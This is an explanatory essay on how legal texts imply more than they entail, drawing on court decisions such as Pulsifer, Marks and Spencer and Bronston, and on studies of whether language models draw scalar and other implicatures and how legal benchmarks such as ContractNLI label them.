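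Lafe Solomon, a senior employee, became acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board in 2010 and stayed on after President Obama nominated him for the permanent post. When an official issued a complaint against an ambulance company on Solomon's authority, the company argued that he had no right to be acting general counsel at the time. The Board replied that (b)(1) named only (a)(1), so its ban covered only first assistants, and Solomon had taken office under (a)(3).

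The Supreme Court rejected this argument. A "notwithstanding" clause determines which provision prevails in a conflict, and naming one conflict doesn't suggest that others are resolved the opposite way. The drafters had a reason to single out (a)(1), because only that subsection contained the mandatory word "shall". In an analogy from Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, reproduced by the Cato Institute, a radio station announces that it plays hits from the '60s, '70s and '80s but, notwithstanding the '60s hits, no British bands. Nobody would tune in to hear the Clash, a British band of the 1970s. The canon "depends on context", as the Harvard Law Review's comment *Appointments* summarises the opinion.

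In this case, the suggested meaning would have narrowed what the text entailed. The ban applied to any "person" serving "under this section", and it covered Solomon unless the Board could find an exception for him. Readers usually infer too much by adding a rule to a text, but they can also do so by adding an exception.

### "And" in a list of conditions

Congress rewrote one of the five safety-valve criteria in 2018. A judge must now find that the defendant "does not have":

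- (A) more than four criminal history points, leaving out points from one-point offences;
- (B) a prior three-point offence; and
- (C) a prior two-point violent offence.

Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, a past prison sentence of more than 13 months usually adds three points, a sentence of 60 days to 13 months adds two, and a shorter sentence adds one. Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced at least 15 years in prison. He had two three-point offences, which gave him features A and B, but no two-point violent offence.

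The government argued that a defendant must lack each of the three features (¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C). Pulsifer argued that a defendant need only lack the combination of all three (¬(A ∧ B ∧ C)). On either reading, a defendant with none of the features meets the criterion and a defendant with all three fails it, so the paragraph entails both results. The paragraph alone does not settle whether a defendant with one or two of the features, like Pulsifer, meets the criterion.

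Justice Kagan, writing for six justices in *Pulsifer*, agreed that grammar permits both readings. Someone who is "not free on Saturday and Sunday" is probably busy on both days, but "don't drink and drive" prohibits only the combination. Replacing "and" with "or" would not have removed the ambiguity. A chef who buys broccoli if the supplier "does not have spinach, eggplant, or cauliflower" probably does so only when all three are missing, but one who places an order if the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread" orders as soon as one runs out. People use what they know about weekends, driving and kitchens to tell these cases apart.

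The majority chose the government's reading for two reasons. The simpler one is that Pulsifer's reading makes A redundant. A defendant with a three-point offence (B) and a two-point violent offence (C) has at least five points, and so always has more than four (A). On Pulsifer's reading, Congress could have deleted A without changing who qualified, and courts presume that Congress doesn't write provisions that do nothing.

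The Court's other reason was that Pulsifer's reading would undermine the criterion's purpose, which is to keep out defendants with serious records. In the Court's example, one defendant has a three-point offence and a two-point violent offence, and another has five violent three-point offences. Pulsifer's reading would exclude the first, who has five points, and admit the second, who has fifteen, because none of the second defendant's crimes was minor enough to score two.

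Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reader would side with Pulsifer. He rephrased "if the defendant does not have" as "unless the defendant has", which makes the combined reading sound natural. Elsewhere in the safety valve, Congress had used "or" where it wanted a single fact to disqualify someone. It had also repeated words such as "was not" where it wanted them to apply to each item separately. The government had conceded in the lower courts that Pulsifer's reading was the "most natural".

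Gorsuch also disputed the arithmetic. The Guidelines tell judges not to count some old convictions, such as a three-point offence whose sentence ended more than 15 years ago. He argued that such an offence is still a three-point offence, so a defendant can have B and C without having A. The majority answered that an offence that adds no points is a zero-point offence.

Gorsuch argued that if doubt remained, the Court had to apply the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The majority held that lenity did not apply because the context left only one plausible reading, although four federal appeals courts had sided with the government on the provision and three with defendants. According to the US Sentencing Commission's analysis of 2021 data, about 66% of drug offenders would have been eligible for relief on Pulsifer's reading, against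 about 44% on the government's.

Both opinions therefore depend on premises from outside the statutory paragraph, namely how the Guidelines count old convictions and what to presume about the way Congress writes. Federal courts must now follow the majority, so a summary can correctly report that any one of the three features disqualifies a defendant. But that rule comes from the wording together with the decision in *Pulsifer*. Before that decision in March 2024, an accurate summary would have reported that the courts disagreed.

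### Silence in a contract

Contracts leave many questions unanswered, and courts sometimes fill the gap with an implied term. Some implied terms come from general law. English statutes, for example, require goods that a business sells to be of satisfactory quality, whether or not the contract mentions it. Others depend on the particular contract, and English courts apply strict tests to these.

In the best-known tests, judges ask whether the contract would fail to work as a business arrangement without the term, and whether the term is so obvious that it goes without saying. To explain obviousness, they imagine an "officious bystander" who interrupts the negotiations to suggest the term, and both parties brush him off with "Oh, of course!" It must also be possible to state the term clearly, and the term must not contradict anything the parties wrote.

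The UK Supreme Court applied these tests in *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015). Marks and Spencer rented offices in London and paid its rent quarterly in advance. The lease let it leave early, on 24 January 2012, if it owed no rent and paid a further sum. It therefore paid the full quarter's rent due on 25 December, left in January, and asked the landlord to refund the rent for the remaining two months. The lease had no refund clause, but Marks and Spencer argued that the court should imply one, since the landlord would otherwise keep rent for a period when the tenant had no right to the building.

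The court refused to imply a term requiring a refund, though many people would expect one. Lord Neuberger wrote that an implied term must be necessary, in the sense that the contract would lack commercial or practical coherence without it. He added that it isn't enough for the term to be fair, or for the parties to have been likely to accept it if someone had proposed it. Professionals had drafted this long and detailed lease. Under settled law, a tenant who pays rent in advance cannot normally recover part of it when the lease ends early. The parties' lawyers would have known that, so the lease's silence suggested that they had left the usual rule in place.

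A model asked whether the tenant can get its money back could easily make the mistake of answering "yes" because a refund seems fair, or of reporting that the lease forbids one. The lease neither grants nor forbids a refund. The tenant loses because of the general law on rent and because its proposed term failed the test of necessity.

In a 2009 case, Lord Hoffmann had described implying a term as part of working out what the contract means. In this judgment, Lord Neuberger preferred to interpret the written words first and only then ask whether anything must be added. Wang and Gilpin similarly propose testing strict entailment first and then asking a lawyer about missing premises.

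### When the law refuses to enforce an implication

In *Marks and Spencer*, the court was not convinced that the contract implied a refund. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court accepted that an answer carried an implication but declined to punish the speaker for it.

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying in his company's bankruptcy case when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but Bronston had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and a jury convicted him of perjury.

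His answer does not entail that he never had a personal account, since he could have added "and so did I" without contradicting himself. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous court, granted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably infer that he had never had one. But the perjury statute covers witnesses who state what they believe to be untrue, and Burger declined to extend it to those who only imply it. The court thought it was the lawyer's job to ask again after an evasive answer, and it reversed the conviction.

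Other branches of law do hold people to what they imply. Levenbook notes that in some countries, including Australia, a publisher sued for defamation cannot escape liability by proving that it never intended an implication that a reasonable person would have understood. Newspaper readers can't question the publisher about what it meant. So whether an implied meaning has legal force depends partly on the area of law, and a reader who correctly spots an implicature still doesn't know whether a court would act on it.

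### Do statutes have implied meaning at all?

The questioner misread Bronston because he assumed that Bronston was trying to be helpful. In Grice's account of implicature, listeners likewise assume that a speaker is cooperating, and so is giving enough relevant information, and they work out what he must mean on that basis.

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor, in *The Language of Law* (2014) and earlier work, doubts that this assumption carries over to legislation. Implicatures depend on norms of cooperation that speaker and listener both accept, but lawmaking is largely strategic. Legislators bargain, and they often settle on vague words because each side hopes the courts will later read them its way. It is therefore unclear which norms of conversation apply to a statute, and readers can be less sure of its implicatures than of those in ordinary talk. Marmor still accepts that statutes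 can imply things, especially where the implication is closely tied to the words, as with many presuppositions. The healthcare bill fits his account well, since its supporters may vote for the same "if" with opposite hopes about other abortions.

The argument is weaker for routine legislation, and much legislation is routine. Nobody drafts the notice period for a parking fine, for example, in the hope that two factions will read it differently. Judges also publish the canons they use, so a drafter who knows them can predict how a court will read a list. Drafters and judges therefore share some norms even where the politics is hostile.

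Intentionalists are more willing to find implied content, and they locate it in what the legislature meant. The legal theorist Larry Alexander, whom Levenbook quotes, holds that legal texts "mean only what the authorities intend them to mean". Levenbook reconstructs the case for this view from two ideas. The first is that what people imply in conversation seems to be what they intended to imply. The second is that a legislature's authority over its statutes seems to include authority over what they mean. If both hold, the implied content of a statute is whatever the legislature intended to imply. A more moderate version replaces the legislature's actual intention with the one an informed reader would reasonably attribute to it.

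Levenbook rejects both versions. She argues against the appeal to actual intentions on the grounds that people can imply things by accident. In her example, an autistic guest hears others tell their host "I've had a wonderful evening" and thinks they are describing past evenings. He remembers one of his own and repeats the sentence. He didn't intend to refer to the party, but his words arguably implied that he was referring to it.

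She objects that the moderate version explains things in the wrong order. Some standard must determine which intentions a reader may reasonably attribute to the legislature. That standard can't be "what it is reasonable to think the legislature intended", or the account would be circular. It must rest on other facts, such as the wording and common practice, but then those facts already fix the implied meaning. She adds that a bill presumably means the same before and after the vote, even though the legislature has not intended anything by it until then.

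An intentionalist can reply that wording and common practice are only evidence of intention. Levenbook needs cases where the evidence supports one implied meaning, the intended meaning was different, and we would still accept the one the evidence supports. The party guest and her church sign that reads "Don't let worries kill you. Let the church help." are meant to be such cases.

In place of intention she proposes norms that any competent reader can apply:

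- A statute refers to the normal type of act unless the text indicates otherwise.
- It stays on one subject until a heading or new section marks a change.
- Its titles and headings are relevant to its meaning.
- It applies only within the legislature's own territory.

For example, a federal statute sets harsher penalties for anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug trafficking crime. Levenbook argues that, under the norm about normal acts, "uses" here means "uses as a weapon." But in *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld the harsher penalty for a man who had offered to trade a gun for drugs.

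Levenbook acknowledges that her list of norms is incomplete and that she hasn't said which norm prevails when two conflict. That leaves hard cases such as *Pulsifer* unresolved, because each side there had respectable norms to cite. She also separates a statute's meaning from its legal effect, so the result in *Smith* doesn't refute her account of what "uses a firearm" implies.

Marmor would be cautious about reading the supplier's rule as a ban on keeping records without agreement, particularly if the wording was a compromise. An intentionalist would ask what the legislature meant to convey. Levenbook would ask how competent readers normally understand such an "if", which makes the ban more likely to be part of the meaning. None of them holds that the words alone guarantee the ban.

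### What ordinary readers infer

If implied meaning depends on how competent readers understand a text, experiments can help to find it. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse recruited about 4,500 people in the United States, along with a group of law students. Participants read short scenarios that each met the conditions for applying a particular canon, and the researchers checked whether people interpreted the rule as the canon predicts.

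In many of the answers, people did not apply a rule to everything its words could cover, a tendency the researchers call intuitive anti-literalism. The study also found regular patterns for which courts have no established canon. For example, people limit words such as "all" and "every" to the obviously relevant group. They take "every employee must wear a badge" to mean only the employees of the firm that posted the notice.

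These results support the general practice of reading statutes with canons, but they help less with disputed cases. The researchers designed each scenario to clearly meet a canon's conditions, whereas the parties in *Echazabal* and *SW General* disputed whether those conditions were met. People could apply *expressio unius* reliably to a list of pets and still not agree on how to read a "notwithstanding" clause.

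The dissent in *Pulsifer* cited a survey that came closer to the dispute. Researchers gave ordinary Americans a sentence with the same structure as the safety-valve criterion. The largest share thought a person became ineligible only by meeting all three conditions, as Pulsifer had argued. The majority still ruled against him, because of the content of the three conditions and how the Guidelines add up points. Few survey participants would know the Guidelines, so a model that reproduced the typical reader's inference would have got the law wrong.

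### Is the strict reading the wrong standard for law?

A lawyer could fairly object that a model should not apply the strict reading because courts don't. Some literal readings are plainly bad law. In a Canadian case from 1919 that Levenbook discusses, a by-law required drug shops to be "closed at 10 p.m." every day. One company closed its shop at ten and reopened it a few minutes later. Strictly, the by-law doesn't specify how long a shop must stay closed, but the court held that the company had broken it. In Massachusetts in 1952, judges read literally a statute on injuries from ice and snow, which appeared under the heading "Repair of Ways and Bridges". They applied it to a nurse who had slipped in July on ice that her employer had dropped on the kitchen floor while defrosting a refrigerator. Levenbook reasonably finds the decision overly literal.

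The objection is right about what clients need. A shopkeeper who asks when she must close wants to know the rule a court would enforce, and telling her only that the by-law doesn't mention reopening would be poor advice. These cases would refute the strict reading if it were a complete theory of what the law is.

But a reader still needs to know which conclusions follow from the text alone and which rest on a canon or on background law, because they can fail for different reasons. A conclusion that the text entails holds unless someone amends the text or another provision overrides it. A conclusion that rests on a canon can fail when a court decides that the canon doesn't fit, as happened to the Ninth Circuit's reading in *Echazabal*. One that rests on background law can fail when that law changes or when the reader has overlooked part of it. In Levenbook's example, a statute lets "any person"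 sue, but an earlier law on time limits gives people only four years to do so.

The distinction could have helped Navorias Sapp. Before the Supreme Court ruled in *Pulsifer*, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, had adopted the reading that favoured defendants. A Florida judge found Sapp eligible for the safety valve and sentenced him to 84 months for a methamphetamine offence with a 15-year minimum. The government appealed, and in November 2024 the Eleventh Circuit (2024) agreed that Sapp was not eligible. A lawyer who told him at his sentencing that he qualified would have stated the law in Florida correctly. If she had added that his eligibility depended on a reading of "and" that four other appeals courts had rejected, he would have known that he might lose the shorter sentence.

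## Do language models draw the implied meanings that people draw?

To give Sapp that warning, a model would need to understand the Eleventh Circuit's reading of "and" and notice that the statute's wording did not guarantee it. Researchers have mostly tested whether models understand implied meanings, using everyday sentences about parties, buses and teenagers. The results changed a lot between 2020 and 2026, partly because newer models can reason at length before they answer.

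### What earlier models inferred

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, a test set of more than 25,000 sentence pairs. Each pair in the part on scalar implicature has a logical label and a pragmatic label, the second for readers who count the implicature as part of the meaning. For example, "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo didn't eat all of it. The logical label for that inference is "neutral", and the pragmatic label is "entailment".

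The researchers tested BERT, an early language model from Google, after training it on the crowdsourced pairs of MultiNLI. For "some" and "all", its answers matched the pragmatic label 55% of the time and the logical label 36%. Its answers on other words were too poor to interpret; for example, it treated "or" and "and" as synonyms. Its answers followed no pattern on "can" and "have to", the pair closest to the "may" and "must" of statutes.

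BERT can't have learned much about implicature from MultiNLI. When three specialists checked 200 of the dataset's sentence pairs, at least two agreed on an implicature in only three pairs. Jeretič and colleagues suspect that BERT learned to draw implicatures earlier, from the ordinary text it was trained to predict. If so, a model can learn to infer "not all" from "some" without anyone labelling that inference as correct.

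In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models understand implied answers to questions. In one of their 600 exchanges, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies that he has to work. The model has to decide whether he means yes or no. People chose the intended answer 86.2% of the time on average. Models that had only learned to predict text scored about 60%, while guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored about 82%, and 86.5% when the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

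The reasoning helped with exchanges such as one in which someone asks if there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings of the prompt when it answered directly, but right under five of them when it reasoned first. By 2023, reasoning seemed to help models understand what people imply, but a larger study in October 2026 found that whether it helps depends on the kind of implied meaning.

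### Longer reasoning makes "some" and "or" more literal

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this "thinking" off or limit its length. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this setting to change only how much each model reasoned, keeping its weights (the numbers set by training) the same.

In a typical question, the model reads that someone said "Some boys play" and must decide whether the speaker thinks that not all the boys play. "Yes" is the enriched reading, which includes the implicature, and "no" is the literal one. Since both readings are legitimate, the researchers recorded which one the model chose instead of marking answers right or wrong. They measured the effect of thinking as the share of enriched answers with thinking minus the share without it.

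Theories of human understanding disagree about how more thinking should affect the number of enriched answers. It should increase if working out an implicature takes effort, but decrease if people enrich automatically and drop the implicature when they check the literal meaning. The results for "some" and "or" mostly fit the second theory. With thinking, 30 of the 40 open models, whose weights anyone can download, read at least one of the two words significantly more literally. Four moved the other way, one changed only when the question called for yes or no, and five showed no significant change.

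On the study's core items, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's share of enriched answers by 28.2 percentage points for "some" and 36.4 for "or". It lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's share by 51.3 and 46.5 points. The core set had only 26 to 33 items per word, so the researchers repeated the test with 300 per word. The table shows the 300-item results for the Qwen models and results on 80 items per word for the others.

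| Change with thinking, in percentage points | "Some", yes/no | "Or", yes/no | "Some", three-way | "Or", three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −37.7 | −37.7 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55.6 | −52.7 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −13.7 | −21.7 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | not tested | not tested |

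GPT-5's thinking can't be switched off completely, so its row compares high effort with minimal effort. Both rises for "or" are within the margin of error.

The three-way question is the closest to a legal one. The model has to assume that the first sentence is true and say whether the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. These are the three labels of natural language inference, and under the strict test only the literal answer is correct. Qwen3-32B's share of enriched answers on "some" fell by 38 points when thinking was turned on, so it must have over-inferred on at least 38% of the items with thinking off. Thinking corrected most or all of those errors. Of the 24 models tested with this version on the larger set, 21 became more literal on at least one of the two words.

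Some models draw fewer implied meanings than people do, even with thinking turned off. In experiments that Kou and colleagues cite, between 54% and 100% of adults rejected sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", presumably because they took "some" to imply "not all". Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, gave the literal answer to 96.7% of yes/no questions about such sentences.

The results were less consistent for "can" and "have to", which matter more for statutes. "The supplier can keep the records" suggests that the supplier doesn't have to. On the larger set, thinking made Qwen3-32B 13.6 points more literal about such words and hardly changed Qwen3-14B. On the core items, thinking made OLMo-3-32B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, 29.7 points less literal. So it would be unsafe to assume that thinking stops a model from reading "may keep" as "need not keep".

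Thinking also didn't make models literal about everything. With thinking, Qwen3-8B improved by 22.2 points at recognising presuppositions and, on one test set, by 17.5 points at interpreting indirect answers like Juan's. It also became slightly more likely to take "good" to mean "not excellent". To interpret Juan's answer, "I have to work", a model has to connect the words with what it knows about Friday evenings, and thinking gives it a chance to do so.

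### When the reading changes

Kou and colleagues also cut off a model's written reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose the enriched reading of "some" for 35.8% of items. The share rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell to 1.1% by the end of the reasoning. In about two-thirds of the cases, the model gave the enriched answer at some early cut and the literal answer at the end. The paper's title refers to this pattern of reaching the implied meaning first and then cancelling it.

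Not every model shows the early rise. Qwen3-32B had already dropped by 17.2 points after 128 tokens, and by 56.7 points at the end. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, enriched readings of "or" fell from 38.4% to zero during reasoning, but those of "some" fell only from 28.2% to 16.7%.

For models that do show the early rise, a little thinking can have the opposite effect to a lot. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 128 tokens, it chose the enriched reading of "some" 37.2 points more often than with thinking off. Its answers became more literal than with thinking off only when it had more than 512 tokens. A firm that capped such a model's reasoning to save money could therefore get more over-inference than if it turned reasoning off.

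The change is hard to spot in the written reasoning. The researchers expected it to follow words such as "technically" or "strictly speaking", but these words came before it in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces where the answer changed. They were also common in traces where the answer didn't change.

A preliminary experiment suggests that the topic of the reasoning matters as well as its length. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a fixed sentence and let it continue. Qwen3.5-9B chose the enriched reading of "some" for 44.9% of items when the sentence was about what the speaker intended to convey, 5.1% when it was about what the words strictly entail, and 1.3% when no sentence was added. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3-8B.

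Instructions in the user's message had less effect than a short period of reasoning. On one set of questions about "some" and "or", the best instruction the researchers found raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that reflected the implied meaning from 1.2% to 3.5%. Taking the answer the model would have given after 128 tokens of reasoning raised it to 20.5%. The instructions were meant to bring out implied meanings, so the experiment doesn't show how well an instruction would suppress them.

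### How training changes the default

Developers usually train a model in stages, and some publish a copy from each stage. Kou and colleagues tested these copies, without any reasoning, to find out at which stage the literal reading appears.

The base version of OLMo-3-7B, trained only to predict text, chose the enriched reading of "some" 75.6% of the time. That share fell to 39.7% after training on examples of written reasoning, then rose to 53.8% after preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, lowered it to 32.1%. In Tülu-3, another model family from the same institute, most of the change came from preference tuning, which lowered the share from 46.2% to 14.1%. Reinforcement learning did not change it further.

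Training for reasoning doesn't always have this effect. When developers trained the original OLMo-3 directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, its share barely moved, ending at 78.2%. When DeepSeek trained a small Qwen model on reasoning traces, the model's share rose from 41.0% to 85.9%. The researchers had predicted that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers would cause the shift toward literal readings. OLMo-2's share fell from 37.2% to 24.4% at that stage, but results from the other model families don't support a general rule.

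These comparisons show that two models of similar size can start with very different readings of the same word. They can't identify the cause, because each training stage changes the data as well as the method. A model's default reading also affects how much thinking can change it. In OLMo-3, thinking lowered the share of enriched readings by 32.1 points after preference tuning, but by only 2.6 points after the last step of reinforcement learning, when the default was already fairly literal.

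### How the question affects the answer

With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more enriched answers to the yes/no question and fewer to the three-way question. Kou and colleagues traced much of the rise on the yes/no question to a greater tendency to answer "yes". When they removed the speaker's sentence, which left nothing to infer from, Sonnet still answered "yes" 7.9 points more often with thinking. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the enriched answer, its share of enriched answers fell by 13 points. Claude Opus 4.8 showed a small rise with both wordings of the yes/no question and no clear change on the three-way question.

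When the speaker's sentence was missing, GPT-5 also answered "yes" more often with more thinking. But that tendency would push its answers towards the enriched reading, so it can't explain why they became more literal. The results for Qwen3-8B are less consistent. On the reworded question, thinking raised its share of enriched answers by 22.7 points, from near zero, so the three-way result is better evidence for that model than the larger yes/no figure.

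Thinking increased enriched readings of "some" by 8.9 points in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 16.9 points in the smaller V4-Flash. In V4-Pro, it also increased inferences such as from "good" to "not excellent" by 41.7 points. These results are harder to judge because the researchers used only the yes/no question for these models, and a greater tendency to answer "yes" could account for some of the increase.

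In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ye-eun Cho (2026) compared two simpler ways of testing a model. One is to ask whether it can conclude "The movie is not excellent" from "The movie is good". The other is to measure whether, after "The movie is good", the model assigns a higher probability to a continuation saying the movie is excellent or to one saying it isn't.

Cho used 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words because people don't treat all such pairs alike. They readily infer "not all" from "some" but are less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm", a variation linguists call scalar diversity. A model that draws these inferences as people do should show similar variation, so always choosing the enriched reading isn't a sign of success.

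The two methods agreed poorly, with correlations ranging from −0.15 to 0.27 across the six models. Measured by probability, the Qwen2 models rarely preferred the enriched sentence. When they had to choose between two numbered sentences, they often chose it close to 100% of the time, but in most of those tests the rate was the same for every pair of words. In Cho's sample prompts, the enriched sentence is always option 1, so a model that preferred the first option would produce the same result. The models were also small and old by the standards of 2026, with at most 7 billion parameters. The study is better evidence of how test design can affect results than of how current systems behave.

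### Giving up an implied meaning

A reader of statutes also has to drop an inference when a later provision cancels it, as the tax clause cancels the ban on keeping records without agreement. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) tests this ability with ImplicatureX, a dataset of 271 short passages, each with an implied meaning and a follow-up that weakens or cancels it. For example, a friend who says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks implies that you could help by buying them. If she adds that Cai must have done it by now, you would probably drop the idea.

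Linguists checked the items, and crowdworkers rated how likely each implied meaning was on a scale from 1 to 7, with or without the follow-up. The models had to label the implied meaning "true" or "false". A model counted as recognising an implied meaning if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising a cancellation if adding the follow-up lowered the probability of "true".

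As a control, the researchers also removed the passage and asked the model only whether the implied statement was true. This table shows how many implied meanings people and two of the strongest models recognised, and how the models did in the control.

| Source of the implied meaning | People | GPT-5.4, thinking | GPT-5.4, no passage | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
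| "Some" suggesting "not all" (46 items) | 100% | 83% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Newspaper articles (31) | 90% | 84% | 45% | 94% | 71% |
| Invented exchanges (144) | 91% | 81% | 44% | 77% | 88% |
| Real telephone conversations (50) | 78% | 44% | 20% | 60% | 64% |

In the control, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every "not all" statement without seeing the "some" sentence that was supposed to imply it, so its 96% score with the sentence is little evidence that it inferred anything. GPT-5.4's results on newspaper articles and invented exchanges are more convincing, because its score nearly halved without the passage.

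The models did worst on real conversation, where people leave more unsaid. Most of the largest models scored below the 50% that guessing would give. The small Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, matched the human score of 78%, so size doesn't explain the low scores. The human scores come from a different measure. People "recognised" an implied meaning if their average rating for it, adjusted for how each person used the scale, was above the midpoint of their ratings. The 78% and 44% are therefore only roughly comparable.

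Models did better at noticing cancellations. In the real conversations, Qwen3-32B with thinking lowered its probability for 84% of the items, compared with 92% for people. GPT-5.4 with thinking did so for only 36%, but the scoring may have understated its performance. The researchers couldn't read GPT-5.4's probabilities directly, so they estimated them from ten answers per item. If all ten were already "false" before the follow-up, the estimate could not fall, and the item counted as a failure.

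Kou and colleagues repeated part of the test on Qwen3-8B. With thinking turned on, its recognition of the implied "not all" fell from 100% to 65.2%, while its recognition of cancellations rose from 46.4% to 94.2%. For reading statutes, that gain would matter more than the loss. However, the cancelling remark in ImplicatureX comes soon after the sentence it cancels, whereas an exception in a statute may be many pages away from the rule it limits.

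Models have come closer to people on a simpler task. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game in which one player gives a clue, such as "early winter", and the other guesses the intended point on a scale from hot to cold. The largest models guessed nearly as accurately as people did. But their guesses varied less than people's, so they reproduced the typical reading better than the range of readings, which can matter as much in a legal dispute.

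### From everyday sentences to legal texts

A search of one archive of research papers found no implicature tests built on statutes, regulations or contracts, though such tests may exist elsewhere. The closest work tests other abilities. *LegalBench* (2023) includes a task in which a model reads part of a court's opinion and decides whether the court relied on a particular tool of interpretation, such as plain meaning. A model can do this by recognising how judges describe their reasoning, without interpreting the statute.

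*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) comes closer. Models guessed hidden terms in real contracts, and when the researchers changed other terms, the guesses shifted accordingly, so the models were using the text. But the paper attributes only about a third of their success to the wording of the particular contract, and two-thirds to general expectations about how such deals work, which are bridging assumptions. A lawyer can learn from a correct guess what the parties probably agreed, but that would not have been enough for Lord Neuberger to imply a term.

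Results from everyday conversation may not carry over to law, because statutes have a different audience. *The Role of Pragmatics in Legal Norm Representation* (2015) quotes Marmor's observation that "the law typically speaks to a legal community, not to lay people". Lawyers share background knowledge that the crowdworkers didn't have, and they know the canons that courts apply.

People infer "not all" from "some" more readily when the speaker has checked every case. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the speaker had checked either everything or only part, and this difference had little effect on most models' answers. With thinking, Qwen3-32B chose the "not all" reading only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge. The gap was much larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 84 points with low effort and 62.5 with high effort. The result for most models points to a likely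 weakness in reading statutes, because courts ask a similar question about legislatures. In *Echazabal*, the Supreme Court considered whether Congress had left out danger to the worker on purpose.

In law, the literal reading is sometimes better and sometimes worse. If a statute requires a supplier to notify customers "by letter or by email", a supplier who does both has complied, and a model that reads "or" literally will get this right. But courts read the "if" in the safety valve as "only if", which a model that reads "if" literally would miss. None of these studies separately measured whether models infer "only if" from "if", although this is one of the most important inferences in legal texts.

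The larger gap in the evidence concerns unstated premises. A model that concludes that Juan isn't coming to the party because he has to work on Friday has assumed that people who have to work that day will miss it. That assumption is right in conversation. Thinking made models better at such inferences, though it also made them more literal about "some". When reading a contract, a model could similarly assume that customers can usually withdraw their consent. It might then tell a customer that her contract lets her withdraw, even if it correctly denies that "some" entails "not all".

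## What do legal reasoning benchmarks measure?

A test can catch a model that reads a right of withdrawal into a contract only if "the contract does not settle this" is one of the possible answers. Most legal benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to compare models) don't include that answer. A typical question asks how much of a bankrupt person's property is safe from creditors, and the answer follows from the rules in the prompt. The main exception is ContractNLI, which applies the three labels of natural language inference to real contracts.

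### ContractNLI

For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which a company that receives confidential information promises to protect it. They found 375 through search engines and the rest in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filings database. The model receives a whole contract, about 2,250 tokens on average, and one of 17 hypotheses, which are the same for every contract. One hypothesis is that the recipient must not reverse engineer objects that embody the confidential information.

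The model has to label the hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. For the first two labels, it must also pick out, as evidence, the sentences or list items that justify its answer, so that a lawyer can check them.

Paralegals reviewed the 17 hypotheses, but a researcher in computational linguistics decided the final labels. Two Amazon Mechanical Turk workers first marked the relevant passages in most of the contracts. The researcher then read most of the test contracts in full, but only the marked passages in the training contracts, so a "not mentioned" label in the training set could mean that both workers missed a clause. Later descriptions of the dataset sometimes credit legally trained annotators, which overstates legal professionals' role.

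Koreeda and Manning discuss a clause in which the recipient "undertakes to permit access to the Confidential Information only to its Representatives". One hypothesis is that the recipient may share some of the information with some of its employees. Another is that it may share some with third parties, such as consultants and professional advisers. According to Koreeda and Manning, the clause entails the first hypothesis but not the second. If the contract also defines "Representatives" to include professional advisers and other business contacts, it entails both. The evidence for the second hypothesis then consists of the clause and the definition, which may be pages apart.

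Under the strict test, the clause alone doesn't entail even the first hypothesis. A contract could define "Representatives" as the recipient's outside lawyers and auditors. The clause would then hold even if no employee could see the information. The label relies on a bridging assumption about whom companies usually mean by "Representatives".

A definition that lists employees would supply that premise, but the clause still wouldn't entail that employees may see the information, because "only" limits access without granting it. A recipient that showed the information to nobody would keep this promise, and a different clause could bar employees without contradicting it. Most readers would still infer that employees may see the information, since there is little reason to mention Representatives who can't. That inference is an implicature, but the benchmark labels it "entailment". The labels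 therefore show whether a contract conveys something, but not whether it entails or only suggests it.

Exceptions were the hardest part for the models of 2021. A contract may forbid the recipient to disclose information to anyone and then add "except its employees or partners". In 7% of contract-hypothesis pairs, such an exception was in a different sentence or list item from the rule it limited. Koreeda and Manning looked at cases where the right answer was the rarer of "entailed" and "contradicted" for that hypothesis. Their model got 72% of these right when there was no distant exception and none right when there was, though only a handful of cases had one.

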